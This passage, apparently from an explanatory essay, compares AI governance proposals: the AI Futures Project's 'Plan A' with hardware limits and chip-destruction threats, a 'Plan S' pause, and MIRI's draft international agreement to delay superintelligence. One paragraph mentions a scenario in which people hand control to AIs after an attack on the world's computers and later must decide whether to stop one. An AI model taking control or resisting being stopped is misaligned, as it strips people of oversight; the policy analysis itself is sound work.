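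A collapse of the deal becomes more dangerous as hardware accumulates. The plan limits the production of computing hardware, but production may still quadruple every year, or increase 64-fold in three years. If the deal collapsed late, a race could begin with far more hardware than if nobody had made a deal. One critic of this buildup warns that the race would be much faster and more dangerous. A reviewer of the scenario replied that people would also know more about alignment by then. The threat to destroy hardware would give only temporary protection, because a country that lost 99% of its chips would recover in about 3.3 years if its remaining stock quadrupled every year.

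The writers' favorite alternative, "Plan S", is an almost complete pause of unspecified length. It would avoid most of this buildup, but they expect it to increase the risk from secret projects and slow some of the most promising safety research.

The AI Futures Project calls Plan A the least bad plan it knows of, and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares it to a fairy tale in which the world's leaders suddenly set aside politics and greed. In a follow-up, *Plan A*, Larsen (2026), one of the scenario's writers, admits to a great deal of uncertainty and asks others to work out competing plans in as much detail.

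The scenario ends with people handing control to AIs they are fairly sure have their interests at heart. So in 2040 people again have to choose between stopping an AI and leaving it in charge. By then they will have had 11 years to study many AIs, and they won't have to decide right after an attack on the world's computers.

### What MIRI's researchers now recommend

Researchers at MIRI now also recommend an agreement between governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes delaying superintelligence until people can develop it safely. It includes the full text of an example agreement, with detailed commentary, so critics can examine its terms much more closely than they could Critch's emitters.

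The proposal acknowledges several drawbacks. People would go without some useful AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would lose money. The agreement would also open some routes to authoritarian rule, though its drafters think the present course is riskier in that respect too. They accept these drawbacks because they expect a race to superintelligence to be worse.

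This agreement is closer to Plan S than to Plan A. It can be reached without a powerful AI, so there would be no such AI to shut down or supervise. People would still have to supervise the governments and inspectors enforcing it until someone knew how to build a superintelligence safely.
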